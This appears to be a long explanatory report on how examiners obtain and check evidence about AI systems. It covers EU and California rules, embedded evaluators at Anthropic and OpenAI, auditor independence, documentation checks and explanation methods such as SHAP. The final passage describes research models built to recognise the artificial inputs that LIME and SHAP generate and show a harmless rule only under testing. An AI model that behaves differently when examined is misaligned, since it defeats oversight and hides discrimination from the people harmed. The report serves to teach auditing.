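The EU's AI Act contains the broadest powers to obtain evidence. The Commission may request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and may either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

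Under the Act, national authorities will be able to see the documentation for high-risk systems and the data that providers used to train and test them. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. This protects trade secrets but could delay an examiner who already suspects that the fault lies in the code, as it does in the nurse's case. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside body, so an official may see the evidence only after somebody has complained.

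California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the means to verify companies' claims. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to admit outside auditors, so much of the evidence is what developers chose to write. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

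The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. Executive orders, including the June 2026 order on AI, direct federal agencies. They can impose duties on private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power.

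The White House accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. It also calls for an independent board committee to oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its promise with a thorough examination and another with a brief review of a few controls.

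Congress may replace some of these promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up model evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

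### Choosing and paying the examiner

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks. But it warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, for instance if its scope is too narrow to capture the main harms.

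An auditor who depends on a provider for repeat business has a reason to accept a narrow scope. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if every sentence in it is true. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessor's findings. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but readers can judge the example on its merits.

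Accreditation adds a check on the auditor. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, a company can obtain a certificate for its AI management system, meaning its policies and processes for managing AI. An accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses the certifier, and the certifier assesses the company. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. It builds on a general standard that bars certifiers from consulting on management systems, which addresses the conflict in Desai's example.

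The certificate is evidence about an organisation's processes. A bank could hold one while its model wrongly refuses 40 percent of eligible applicants with gaps in their files. An examiner would need performance evidence to find the problem, and would then have reason to ask why the bank's processes missed it. The company also still chooses and pays its certifier.

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluator. In September 2026 it announced that Accenture, a consultancy, would evaluate its models and test their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture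 on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are not yet any standards for evaluators' access or reporting, or a settled system for funding independent evaluation.

The following month, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on how much the contract matters to it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may have an interest in its clients trusting the technology.

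Banking shows that an industry can pay for supervision without choosing the supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its money from fees that national banks must pay. A bank that receives an unfavourable finding can't switch to a different regulator unless it changes its type of charter. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, with somebody else assigning the evaluators.

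An examiner's independence depends on who its findings are for as well as who pays it. OpenAI's November agreements also cover Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessment written mainly for the company's researchers gives outsiders less to use in judging the company.

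### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more ambitious form of access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. To let outsiders confirm that companies were doing so, it proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

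Under the proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact material sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has already lost on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei answers that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This rules out the crudest abuse but does not settle what happens when the evidence for an unfavourable finding is proprietary, as evidence from inside the company must often be.

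Chiodo and Edwards also fear that evaluators will come to identify with the company. Chiodo imagines them getting a badge and a desk, going for drinks with the staff on Fridays and finding it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo still wants auditors to have access to staff, and much access of that kind probably brings some risk of friendship. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk, as would having their conclusions reviewed by colleagues who never visit the company.

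Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since some supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. These supervisors have legal authority and answer to a public body, whereas Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily. Yet even legal authority did not prevent capture. In a 2009 report commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis, Columbia finance professor David Beim described supervisors who had grown too deferential to the banks where they worked, and a culture that discouraged staff from voicing concerns. A rule against holding equity, like Anthropic's, would not have solved that problem.

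Evaluators also need enough people. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research is also sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Teams of this size can examine only a few claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around developers' specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

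Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a pledge similar to Amodei's in September, but Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of employee-level access. Apollo will have access to selected models and records, and METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, although METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

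Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo has to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also means that interviews mostly produce leads, and Apollo needs access to records to turn them into evidence.

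*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to the report, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

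Readers of the report therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything is, but they can't check the reasoning. This matters more than usual because much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. A different evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

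Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had raised a broader form of this concern in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature, because the science of how humanity might lose control of AI is young and companies seldom make standardised claims that anyone could verify. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to reach one. AI evaluators have no such settled methods, and outsiders can't help to develop them if they see only the evaluators' judgment. Cotra accepts that evaluators have a valuable role, but wants the evidence itself to be public.

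In November a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee did not get the evidence it would need to judge Anthropic's answer.

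Four days before that reply, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could require companies to show the unredacted evidence to a public body that must keep it confidential. Competitors would still not see Anthropic's secrets, and METR would no longer be the only outsider able to say whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

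## Transparency: checking what the provider discloses

METR was able to publish a table of the evidence it couldn't discuss. Most disclosures have no such list, so an examiner has to know what a complete set of documents would contain to notice that something is missing.

### What a complete file contains

The EU's AI Act has one of the most detailed lists of what providers must document. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before they sell a system and to keep it up to date, and the Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. The provider must describe where its training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. It must also identify the system's version, explain how that version relates to earlier ones, and record relevant changes over the system's life. The documentation also covers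 the system's intended purpose, main design choices, expected accuracy (including for particular groups) and foreseeable unintended outcomes.

Annex IV requires the provider to include its testing methods, the main characteristics of its test data, its test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so the examiner knows whom to question. It doesn't require a separate list of the failures the provider found and what it did about them. An examiner should request one anyway, and can compare it with the test logs and the record of changes.

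Deployers get a shorter document, the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists its contents. The public gets an entry in an EU database, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out. For a hiring or credit system, each audience gets roughly the following.

| Item | Regulator | Deployer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Input specifications or other relevant details, "when appropriate" | Basic description, plus the instructions for use |
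| Version and changes | Full history and planned changes | Planned changes | Name and reference that identify the system |
| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test results | Methods, logs and signed reports | Expected accuracy; results for groups "when appropriate" | Whatever the instructions for use contain |
| Known risks | Sources of risk and unintended outcomes | Circumstances that may lead to harm | Whatever the instructions for use contain |
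| Responsible persons | Provider and signatories of test reports | Provider's contact details | Provider's contact details |

The words "when appropriate" leave much to the provider's judgment. In the nurse's case, if the vendor had thought input specifications worth including, the bank might have learned that the software treated blank months as missed payments. Without them, the bank would have had little reason to ask.

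Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, according to SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration*. Providers that conclude their system isn't high-risk, even though it belongs to a listed area such as hiring, must still register it and name the exemption they rely on. Amendments in 2026 removed the duty to summarise the grounds for that conclusion.

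*Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) divides audiences similarly in medicine, distinguishing what developers owe to patients, to health professionals and to themselves. The duty to themselves matters because a developer that never recorded who labelled its scans can't tell a hospital or a regulator later.

### Documents for general-purpose models

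Developers of general-purpose models often publish a model card, a short description of a model's intended uses, performance and limits. Some publish a system card, which is usually longer and also covers safety tests and the safeguards around the model. These documents can be long and still omit basic facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that six of 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

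Under the AI Act, these developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build products on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Article 53*). Providers of open-source models only need the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses systemic risk.

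A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for the first two duties. Crosses on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* show whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Those companies should receive their items without asking. The authorities get theirs only after the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose. The form is optional even for developers that have signed the code, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published*, but signatories commit to providing the information in it.

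A regulator can learn a model's number of parameters, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XI* lists as mandatory information, but the public may never find out. A hospital that builds a triage tool on the model gets information about the model but still has to document the tool, because the developer knows nothing about the hospital's patients.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining their safety standards and how they assess risk. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, they must also post a transparency report before releasing a model, with their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can include this report in its system card.

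The law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote in its analysis that the bill simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer with a weak procedure could apparently comply by describing it accurately. Singer and colleagues write that one of the choices California has to make in implementing the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

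Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes this approach because it leaves room for experiment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Both descriptions seem right. The published framework is still useful to an examiner because it records what the company promised.

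### Checking the documents

An examiner can begin by marking each item on the list of required contents as answered, vague or missing. Vague answers cause the most trouble. The vendor of the loan model could write under data cleaning that it "treats missing values with a standard method", which would conceal the fault. The examiner needs the actual rule, which is that a blank month is treated as a missed payment. Wan and colleagues had the same problem with their index. Earlier editions gave companies a point for descriptions as broad as "text generation", so the 2025 edition asks which capabilities the developer specifically trained the model for.

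A reader can next check whether the documents are consistent with each other. The intended use in the brochure should match the one in the instructions, and totals should equal the sum of their parts. For example, IBM reported to the index that one of its models cost about $10 million, made up of $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for experiments with settings, the final pre-training run and later training. These figures add up to the total, which rules out an arithmetic mistake, but invented figures could add up too.

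Discrepancies can have innocent causes. The index's average appears as 40 in the paper's abstract, 40.69 in its results and 41 on the project's website, apparently because of rounding. Elsewhere the paper refers to 14 companies when it scored 13, which looks like a mistake. It makes sense to ask about such differences before suspecting anyone of concealment. It would be more serious if a company promised outside testing of every new model in its SB 53 framework, then listed no outside testers in a transparency report.

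Agreement between documents is weak evidence if their authors all copied the same wrong number. The examiner therefore traces at least one important figure back to the raw records.

Suppose the maker of Product X, the fictional program that looks for signs of prediabetes, states in its brochure that version 2.1 misses 3 percent of patients who have the condition. The claim being tested allows it to miss up to 5 percent. The instructions for use give the same 3 percent figure and cite a signed test report. According to the report, Product X missed 30 of 1,000 patients whose blood tests showed prediabetes.

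The examiner asks for the table behind the report, with one row for each patient, and finds 1,080 patients with prediabetes. A note explains that the maker excluded 80 of them because their health records were incomplete. Product X had analysed these patients too, and missed 40. With them back in the count, the miss rate is:

(30 + 40) / (1,000 + 80) = 70 / 1,080 = 6.5 percent

The maker could reply that nobody should use Product X on incomplete records. That would be a good answer if the instructions included this restriction and the software rejected such records. But the claim covers adults at risk of diabetes in general clinics and doesn't mention complete records, so the 80 patients belong in the count and the product is over its limit. Nobody falsified a number, and the examiner found the problem by asking how 1,080 patients became 1,000.

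The table could also contain copying errors. To check, the examiner draws rows at random and compares each with the original blood result, preferably obtained from the laboratory rather than the maker. As with test cases, 59 rows without an error only rule out an error rate above 5 percent, which is rather loose when the miss rate is itself a few percent. With 299 error-free rows, the limit is 1 percent.

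Reproducing a result tests the software as well as the paperwork. The examiner runs the same version on the same cases with the same settings and compares the outputs. A conventional classifier should normally give identical answers. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the examiner and provider should agree beforehand how large a difference they will accept. Reproduction can't replace the trace, because it repeats any mistake in the choice of cases. For example, rerunning Product X on the maker's 1,000 patients would give 3 percent again.

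Finally, the examiner confirms that the version described in the documents is the one in use. For software installed at a clinic, the test log can include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the program file that in practice changes whenever the file does. If the clinic's copy gives the same hash, the file is the same. The examiner still has to check the settings, because if a clinic raises the cutoff for an alert, the software will miss more patients even though the file is identical.

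Models that run on the provider's servers are harder to check because the provider can replace one without the deployer noticing. Providers may also serve a compressed version that behaves slightly differently from the one they tested. The examiner can compare the version number with the published record of changes and rerun a fixed set of test cases on the live service. All 13 companies in the index published a record of changes, but six disclosed no procedure for numbering and retiring versions.

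Some of these checks need more than public documents. When a notified body examines a high-risk system, the European Commission's *Annex VII* allows it full access to the training and test data where relevant. The body may demand further evidence or tests, and must run suitable tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Providers that assess their own compliance, as most will, don't need this examination before sale.

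### How much companies disclose

Wan and colleagues chose 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports about their flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports on six other companies from public sources. Two scorers independently judged each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

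The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, and eight of the 13 earned no points for its size, composition or availability. Their disclosures about testing were uneven, which affects the checks above.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
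| Code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model was released | 4 |
| Code and prompts needed to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Measurements of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

An outsider could therefore read capability results from almost every company and reproduce them for AI21 Labs and IBM. The zero in the last row applies to those two as well. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but 200 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. It then answered 600 of the 800 new questions correctly, or 75 percent, so the published score of 80 percent overstates how well it handles unfamiliar questions. A reader who doesn't know the overlap can't make this correction.

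The average score fell 17 points from the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The drop doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, many became stricter, and the set of companies changed. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 to 30 percent. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

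A point on the index shows that a company made information public, but not that the information is true. A company can also earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the data. The scores describe flagship models as of May 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they may understate what the same companies disclose now.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that 13 organisations had made uneven progress in documenting the effects of their models. It also noted that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead companies to share information privately rather than publicly. The review covered more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

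### Public evidence for medical AI

A doctor choosing a medical AI product may not have access to evidence that the maker showed a notified body but never published. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 radiology products with a CE mark, which permits sale in the EU, and found them for only 36. In a 2025 follow-up, Antonissen and colleagues found studies of 66 percent of the 173 such products on the market in 2023.

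The proportion of products with a published study nearly doubled, but the market also grew, so about 60 products still had none, almost as many as before. Most of the research measured accuracy. The share of products with studies of their effect on doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs rose from 18 to 31 percent.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised and, for many of them, a summary of the evidence. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6 percent of the devices had documents that reported the race or ethnicity of the test subjects. A hospital therefore usually can't tell from the public record whether a device's test subjects resembled its own patients.

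A maker that has published no study may still have tested its product and shown the results to the regulator in confidence. An examiner who finds a published study still has to check that it matches the claim in intended use, patients and product version, since it may concern an earlier version.

### Objections to disclosure

Many critics doubt that publishing facts about a complex system helps anyone judge it. Hauer and colleagues largely agree that disclosures alone reveal very little, but some faults are visible in the documents without any understanding of the model. They give the example of a face recognition system that admits 50 employees to a well-lit building. It would usually be unsuitable for finding criminals in street video, and an examiner could discover the mismatch by comparing the original requirements with the new use.

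A provider might also hide a damaging fact in tens of thousands of pages. The AI Act requires concise and clear instructions for deployers, but a regulator's file can be enormous. Instead of reading all of it, the examiner can trace a few important figures by following references from one document to the next. The examiner can also insist that the provider cite the exact record behind each figure, and treat any figure without a citation as unsupported.

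AI can help search for what companies disclose. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent look for public information. On average, the agent found more than the people on 13 indicators per company, and the people found more than the agent on eight. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its results. The people missed some information that the agent found, so when an examiner reports that a company hasn't disclosed something, the examiner may just not have found it.

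Providers' own objections usually concern secrecy. They give commercial and security reasons for limiting access, and details of training data may also help plaintiffs in a copyright suit. Giving different information to different audiences partly addresses these concerns, and the AI Act requires the authorities to maintain confidentiality. On security, Wan and colleagues argue that a company can describe its protections against model theft in general terms with little or no downside. Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

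IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because IBM's model cost only $10 million to build and the company has fewer expensive secrets to protect. A developer can also release a model's parameters for anyone to download without disclosing other information about the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

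Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure can't create the trust that public disclosure does. A regulator can act on a full private disclosure, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator. Voluntary public disclosure is unlikely to solve this, because companies have more reason to publish some results than others. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results attract customers, while published risk results could help someone sue.

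## Interpretability: testing explanations of individual decisions

A bank could publish everything about the model it used when it refused the nurse a loan, including every parameter, and she might still not know why she was refused. How well anyone can explain that one decision depends on the kind of model the bank uses.

### Models that people can read

Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. A scorecard adds up points for income, debts and payment history, so a clerk can redo the sum by hand and see which items put an applicant past the cutoff. A short decision tree, which applies a few yes-or-no tests in order, is just as easy to follow. An examiner doesn't have to check whether the explanation is faithful, because it is the calculation that produced the decision.

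A simple formula can still be hard to read in practice. Few people could follow a scorecard with 300 lines, and someone who doesn't know how the bank calculates a "stability index" would learn little from a line with that name. Reading a scorecard also wouldn't have uncovered the fault in the nurse's case, because it arose before her data reached the model.

Large neural networks are too complex to read, and so are boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, so people rely on post-hoc explanations. Most are local, meaning that they explain a single decision rather than the model's general behaviour. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that these explanations appeal to providers because they work with a model of any complexity and don't require the provider to disclose it. The two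 main types are feature attributions, which divide the responsibility for an output among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the decision.

### Dividing the responsibility with Shapley values

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses an idea from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members according to what each contributes. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

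The method needs a reference applicant for comparison. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have the real applicant's values and all other inputs have the reference values. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i switches from the reference value to the applicant's value. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the inputs in S have switched before i, if the inputs switch one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of input i is therefore the average effect of switching it, over all possible orders.

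Suppose that only two of the nurse's inputs differ from those of the reference applicant, who earns $80,000 and has missed no payments. The nurse earns $60,000, and her file wrongly shows 24 missed payments. The model estimates these risks of default:

| | Income of $80,000 | Income of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| 24 missed payments | 9 percent | 11 percent |

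With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each has a weight of one half. If missed payments switch first, they raise the risk from 5 to 9 percent. If they switch second, they raise it from 6 to 11 percent. The same reasoning applies to income:

Missed payments: ½ × (9 − 5) + ½ × (11 − 6) = 4.5 percentage points

Income: ½ × (6 − 5) + ½ × (11 − 9) = 1.5 percentage points

The two values add up to 6 points, the whole gap between the nurse's 11 percent and the reference applicant's 5 percent. On their own, missed payments add 4 points and the lower income adds 1. The remaining point arises only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally. Other formulas could split it differently, so the attribution depends on a convention as well as on facts about the model.

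The explanation also depends on the choice of reference applicant. The vendor might argue that it is fairer to compare the nurse with similar people, and choose a reference applicant who earns $80,000 but also has a gap in the file, and therefore 24 recorded missed payments. That applicant's risk is 9 percent. Because both applicants have 24 missed payments, switching that input changes nothing. Missed payments therefore get a Shapley value of zero, and income gets the full 2 points. The model and the nurse's file have not changed, and the arithmetic is correct.

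Bordt and colleagues demonstrate this effect with an invented dataset of two population groups. When they changed the reference data from one group to both, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other. In the nurse's case, an examiner could object that the bank would also have refused the second reference applicant, since 9 percent is above its 8 percent cutoff. Comparing two refused applicants can't explain why the bank refused one of them.

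Real models have more inputs. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets, although it can calculate them exactly for models made of decision trees. The software also typically averages over many reference applicants.

### Counterfactual explanations

One counterfactual explanation for the nurse is that the bank would have lent to her if she had missed no payments, because the model would have put her risk at 6 percent. Suppose the model would also put her risk at 7.5 percent if she earned $110,000 and had the same 24 missed payments. Then the bank could tell her instead that she would have got the loan with that income.

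Both explanations are true, but only the first would alert her to the error in her file. After reading the second, she would probably look for a better-paid job.

Software that generates counterfactuals usually searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. But there is no natural way to compare $50,000 of income with 24 missed payments, so the result depends on how the programmer measures the size of a change. If the programmer counts the inputs that change, both explanations are the same size, because each changes one input.

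The number of possible counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of inputs. Bordt and colleagues applied a common type of black-box model to the German Credit Dataset, a standard collection of loan records with 20 features, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. A developer who wants to understand the model may welcome this variety, but it is a problem for the applicant because someone else decides which counterfactual she sees.

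### Checking an explanation against the model

Suppose the bank tells an examiner that missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. With black-box access, the examiner can change the 24 missed payments to none and resubmit the application. The risk falls to 6 percent, and the bank would approve her. Raising her income to $80,000 instead lowers the risk only to 9 percent, so the bank would still refuse her. Both results support the bank's explanation and would count against an explanation that named income alone.

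The examiner has to be careful about how to remove a feature. In this system, leaving the payment history blank would change nothing, because the software turns blank months into missed payments. The examiner might then wrongly conclude that the payment history didn't matter. The examiner can avoid this mistake by replacing the payment history with a realistic value, ideally the applicant's true record.

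Removing a factor can also fail to reveal a real cause. If an applicant has both a bankruptcy and 24 missed payments, and either is enough for a refusal, deleting one doesn't change the decision. Testers are more likely to find such causes if they also check the risk score, and if they remove suspected causes together as well as separately.

The examiner learns little about the provider's other explanations from one successful check. If 59 randomly chosen explanations all passed, that would support the claim that fewer than 5 percent of the provider's explanations fail, by the calculation used earlier for test cases.

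An examiner can easily test whether an explanation is stable by raising the nurse's income by $100 and asking for a new one. If the risk stays at 11 percent but the main reason changes from missed payments to income, neither explanation deserves much confidence. Some methods give different results even when nothing has changed. LIME, another common attribution method, generates random variations of the application and fits a simple formula to the model's answers, so it may produce a different ranking each time. An examiner should therefore run the method twice on the same application before changing anything.

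An explanation may be unstable because the model's output changes abruptly at some threshold. The explanation should then change too, so instability is not always a fault of the method. A stable explanation can also be worthless. A bank that told every refused applicant "your income was too low" would pass the stability test even if it had refused some of them for other reasons.

The explanation of a decision can vary considerably with the method used. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to a model that uses 12 features to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. For one person, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, whereas a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains.

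Such a disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong, since the two methods measure different things. SHAP compares the person with a reference population, while LIME measures how the output changes near the person's own values. Agreement is reassuring but can mislead if the methods share a weakness. For instance, both may test the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur in real life.

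The most basic test is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. The examiner, or the provider under supervision, replaces the model's parameters with random numbers, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and generates the explanations again. The new explanations should be very different from the originals. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced much the same picture after randomisation, so they were mostly tracing the outlines of objects.

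Bordt and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of randomisation. They trained one model on correct breast cancer diagnoses and another on randomly assigned ones. The first reached 96 percent accuracy and the second 36 percent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. A doctor who saw only the explanations would have been unlikely to notice that one of the models had learned nothing useful.

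The randomisation test requires access to the parameters or the provider's cooperation, while the others need only queries to the model and the explanation software. All of them can expose a bad explanation. But Bordt and colleagues argue that when two reasonable methods pass and still disagree, no further test can show which is more correct, because a complicated model has no single true ranking of reasons to compare them with.

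That argument applies more to rankings than to specific claims about the model. For example, the claim that the bank's model would have approved the nurse with no missed payments is either true or false, and an examiner can check it with one query.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want to find the tool's mistakes, so both benefit from an informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan, by contrast, has a reason to prefer an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for challenging the decision.

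The bank also has many explanations to choose from, because it can select the explanation method, its settings and, for methods like SHAP, the reference data. It can even select the model with the explanations in mind. In one of Bordt and colleagues' experiments, two models had similar accuracy and gave the same prediction for 94 percent of diabetes patients, yet their explanations could differ considerably even when their predictions matched. With the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

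A bank can make each choice for a respectable technical reason, without fraud, and still end up with explanations that suit it. An outsider who objects to the choice of model would have to argue that the bank should have used a different, equally accurate one.

Developers can also deliberately build models that mislead explanation methods, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built models that discriminated by race or gender in data about criminal defendants, loan applicants and local crime rates. Each model had a component for recognising the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate, which tend to look unlike real ones. The model applied a discriminatory rule to real cases and a harmless rule to artificial ones, so the explanation methods largely attributed its decisions to harmless features. The deception worked better against LIME than against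 SHAP.

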